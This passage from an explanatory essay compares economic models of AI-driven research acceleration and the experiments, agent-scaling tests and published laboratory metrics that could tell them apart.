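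### What each model predicts

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, and AI labour becomes steadily cheaper and more plentiful. At first, all the models predict much the same speed-up, as bugs waste fewer runs and chips sit idle less often. Their predictions differ once these easy gains run out.

| | Fixed experiment time | Compute and labour as complements | Limited parallel work | Self-sustaining feedback |
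|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | levels off | levels off | levels off until coordination improves | keeps rising |
| Number of experiments | can rise side by side, but not in sequence | stops rising once the chips are full | can rise, with more duplicates | rises as experiments get cheaper, unless each one teaches more instead |
| Idle chip time | can persist while researchers wait for results | close to zero, with jobs queuing | can persist for lack of distinct ideas | close to zero |
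| Experiments' share of research spending | no clear trend | rises | no clear trend | stays low |
| Effect of doubling the chips | small | large | small | helpful but not necessary |

The predictions about spending come from the CES formula. Suppose a laboratory splits its research budget equally between labour and experiments, and labour becomes ten times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, experiments' share of the budget rises to 67%. If the elasticity is 2, the laboratory buys so much more labour that experiments' share falls to 9%. If the elasticity is 1, the share doesn't change, and feedback can sustain itself only if experiments' share is low.

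Adding chips would show whether a shortage of compute is the problem. It wouldn't distinguish slow experiments from poor coordination, since more chips do little for either. Faster chips would help with slow experiments, and better tools for dividing up work would help with coordination. A laboratory's limit may also change over time. For example, a laboratory that is using all its chips may find ways to make experiments smaller, after which compute may no longer be the limit.

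In the OpenAI figures that Naam cited, token use rose far more than the number of experiments, and explaining the gap requires several of these measurements. The chips may have been fully in use, the agents may have repeated each other's work, or researchers may have chosen better experiments. Data on idle chips and waiting times would help to narrow down the explanations.

The pace of research alone can distinguish the models only after labour has grown a great deal. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour makes research between 1.8 and 3.2 times as fast, depending on how well labour substitutes for compute. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's overall pace was wider than that, so such a rough measurement could hardly separate the models. With a hundred times the labour, research would be between 2 and 10 times as fast.

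### The gain from each new model

Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test for self-sustaining feedback, based on how much more research a laboratory gets done with each better model. They multiply r by the increase in research effort for each point on Epoch AI's capability index, and then by the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency improves by a fixed factor. If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

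They set r at 1 and estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence for any benefit from AI was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, about what sixteen increases of 9% would produce. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only researcher uplift, while research effort depends on chips too. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute, the gain would be only about 5% per point.

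The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is between these two estimates of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain.

Spending data could provide a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from earlier estimates that a one-point improvement in a model is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of it. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, each point increases its research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even at the top of that range, the laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running them to reach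 the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the current share.

### Growing groups of agents

To measure the limits on parallel work, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speed run, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Progress may slow because agents duplicate each other's work or because the easy ideas run out, and one group's results can't distinguish between these causes. If every group starts from the same code, they all have the same ideas left to find, so differences in their early progress come from the number of agents.

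Suppose ten agents take 20 days to cut the training time by 10%, and a hundred agents take five days. Ten times as many agents worked only four times as fast, because they duplicated some work and had to coordinate. If ten fresh agents then start from the improved code and take 25 days to cut another 10%, ideas have become 25% harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether larger groups had become more useful. Each agent would need the same number of chips throughout, or the test might measure a shortage of compute.

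A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so an agent could do about 7,000 in a row in a week. The test would therefore be of little use for studying slow experiments. Researchers could also run a version with the same chips and agents but hold back every result for a day, to measure how much the wait slows progress.

METR (2026) has begun preliminary runs with agents on the same problem, but varies the budget. It wants to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI, counting the costs of AI use, chips and human labour. It estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. Dollars per 1% improvement give research output a unit, though only for this one problem. The Decoder points out that the study covers AI working alone, while researchers usually use it as a tool.

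Results from short tests could also be too optimistic. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the agent can find only the easy improvements, just as a robot might reach only the low apples, a burst of early progress mainly shows how many easy improvements people had not yet made. A useful test has to continue after that burst ends.

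### Half the chips, twice the labour

Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the best way to make progress on these questions. They suggest, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they achieve. Random assignment would keep the budgets from depending on how well a team's research was going. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour at random.

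Suppose a laboratory divides its teams at random into four groups. One carries on as before, one gets half the chips, one gets twice the AI labour, and one gets both changes. If labour and compute have equal weight, and doubling both would double progress, the CES formula gives these results compared with the unchanged teams:

| Elasticity of substitution | Half the chips | Twice the AI labour | Both changes |
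|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73x | 1.46x | 1.13x |
| 1 | 0.71x | 1.41x | 1.00x |
| 0.71 (manufacturing) | 0.69x | 1.38x | 0.91x |
| 0.5 | 0.67x | 1.33x | 0.80x |

The experiment needs the teams with both changes. Halving the chips and doubling the labour each give a team twice as much labour per chip, so we can't separate the elasticity from the weight on compute using those two groups alone. The teams with both changes have four times as much labour per chip. Their result equals the product of the other two results if the elasticity is 1, and is smaller if the elasticity is lower.

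With the manufacturing elasticity, the shortfall is only 5%. Research teams' results vary much more than that. If the results of similar teams typically differed by about 50%, a laboratory would need nearly 2,000 teams in each group to detect the shortfall reliably. A tenth of the chips and ten times the labour would produce a shortfall of 35%, which the laboratory could detect with about 20 teams per group.

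No laboratory is likely to take 90% of the chips away from 40 human teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier version of the experiment that uses AI labour in place of human labour. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be easier still. But a manager would have to tell a gain of 1.38x from one of 1.41x to distinguish the manufacturing elasticity from 1. Questions about tenfold changes would separate the answers better, though managers have less experience with changes that large.

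Even a large trial could miss the importance of near-frontier experiments. Suppose 80 teams each have 0.1% of the compute of a frontier training run. A team that loses half its chips can run the same number of experiments at half the size, and its progress on small models may hardly suffer. The laboratory might conclude that labour easily replaces compute, even though many of the team's ideas would fail in large models. Checking for this by testing each team's best idea at 10% of frontier scale would take as much compute as eight frontier runs. The teams could also borrow findings from large experiments elsewhere in the company, which would make their own chips seem less important. But a short trial might underestimate how well labour can replace compute, because it gives teams little time to adapt to their new budgets.

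Ho and Whitfill therefore also propose scaling studies, which test how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. If most algorithms carry over, a shortage of compute matters less. Another proposal is to vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much software progress comes from data. Gundlach and colleagues have done small studies of these kinds, as has the Dwarkesh Podcast. Ho and Whitfill accept that very few organisations could afford such tests at frontier scale.

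### What laboratories would have to publish

Laboratories could publish much of the necessary information without running any trials. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how easy each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be. About half mainly concern human oversight of AI. These are the most relevant to the pace of research:

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | What is public |
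|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | high | low | companies often report it |
| Staff surveys on AI use | high | low | some results, including Anthropic's |
| Gains in compute efficiency | moderate to high | low to moderate | outside estimates |
| How researchers spend their time | moderate | low to moderate | very little |
| Number and performance of researchers | moderate to high | moderate to high | rough headcounts |
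| Compute's share of R&D spending | high | moderate | partial figures from company filings |
| Compute used for each activity | moderate to high | high | rough outside estimates |

Companies mostly publish the less sensitive metrics, which are less useful for choosing between the models. A benchmark score or a survey doesn't show whether chips are fully used. The split of compute between running experiments and running AI researchers would be much more useful, but publishing it could reveal a company's resources and productivity to competitors. Compute's share of total spending is less sensitive, but it combines the two uses, so it could rise because either one grew.

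None of the 14 metrics counts experiments or records how long they take. In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring reports on how much compute, training runs and experiments hold back progress. A log of each research job's chip count, waiting time and run time would provide most of the evidence on experiments and idle chips. Adding the compute used by AI agents would show how these figures change as AI labour grows.

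Some companies already publish internal data voluntarily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* included previously unreleased figures, but Anthropic chose which ones to release, and outsiders can't check them. METR noted that the company's February risk report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers had to rely on the judgement of the few people who had seen that evidence, as they did with the redacted material in METR's later assessment.

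Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive metrics confidentially to governments or auditors, or that governments could publish only industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies but hide the differences between them, so researchers would again have a single series in which labour and compute grow together. Confidential reports on each company would preserve those differences, but only for the people allowed to read them.

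Even complete reports might come too late. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace of research. The metrics would then show almost full automation but little acceleration. Automating that last activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured level of automation.
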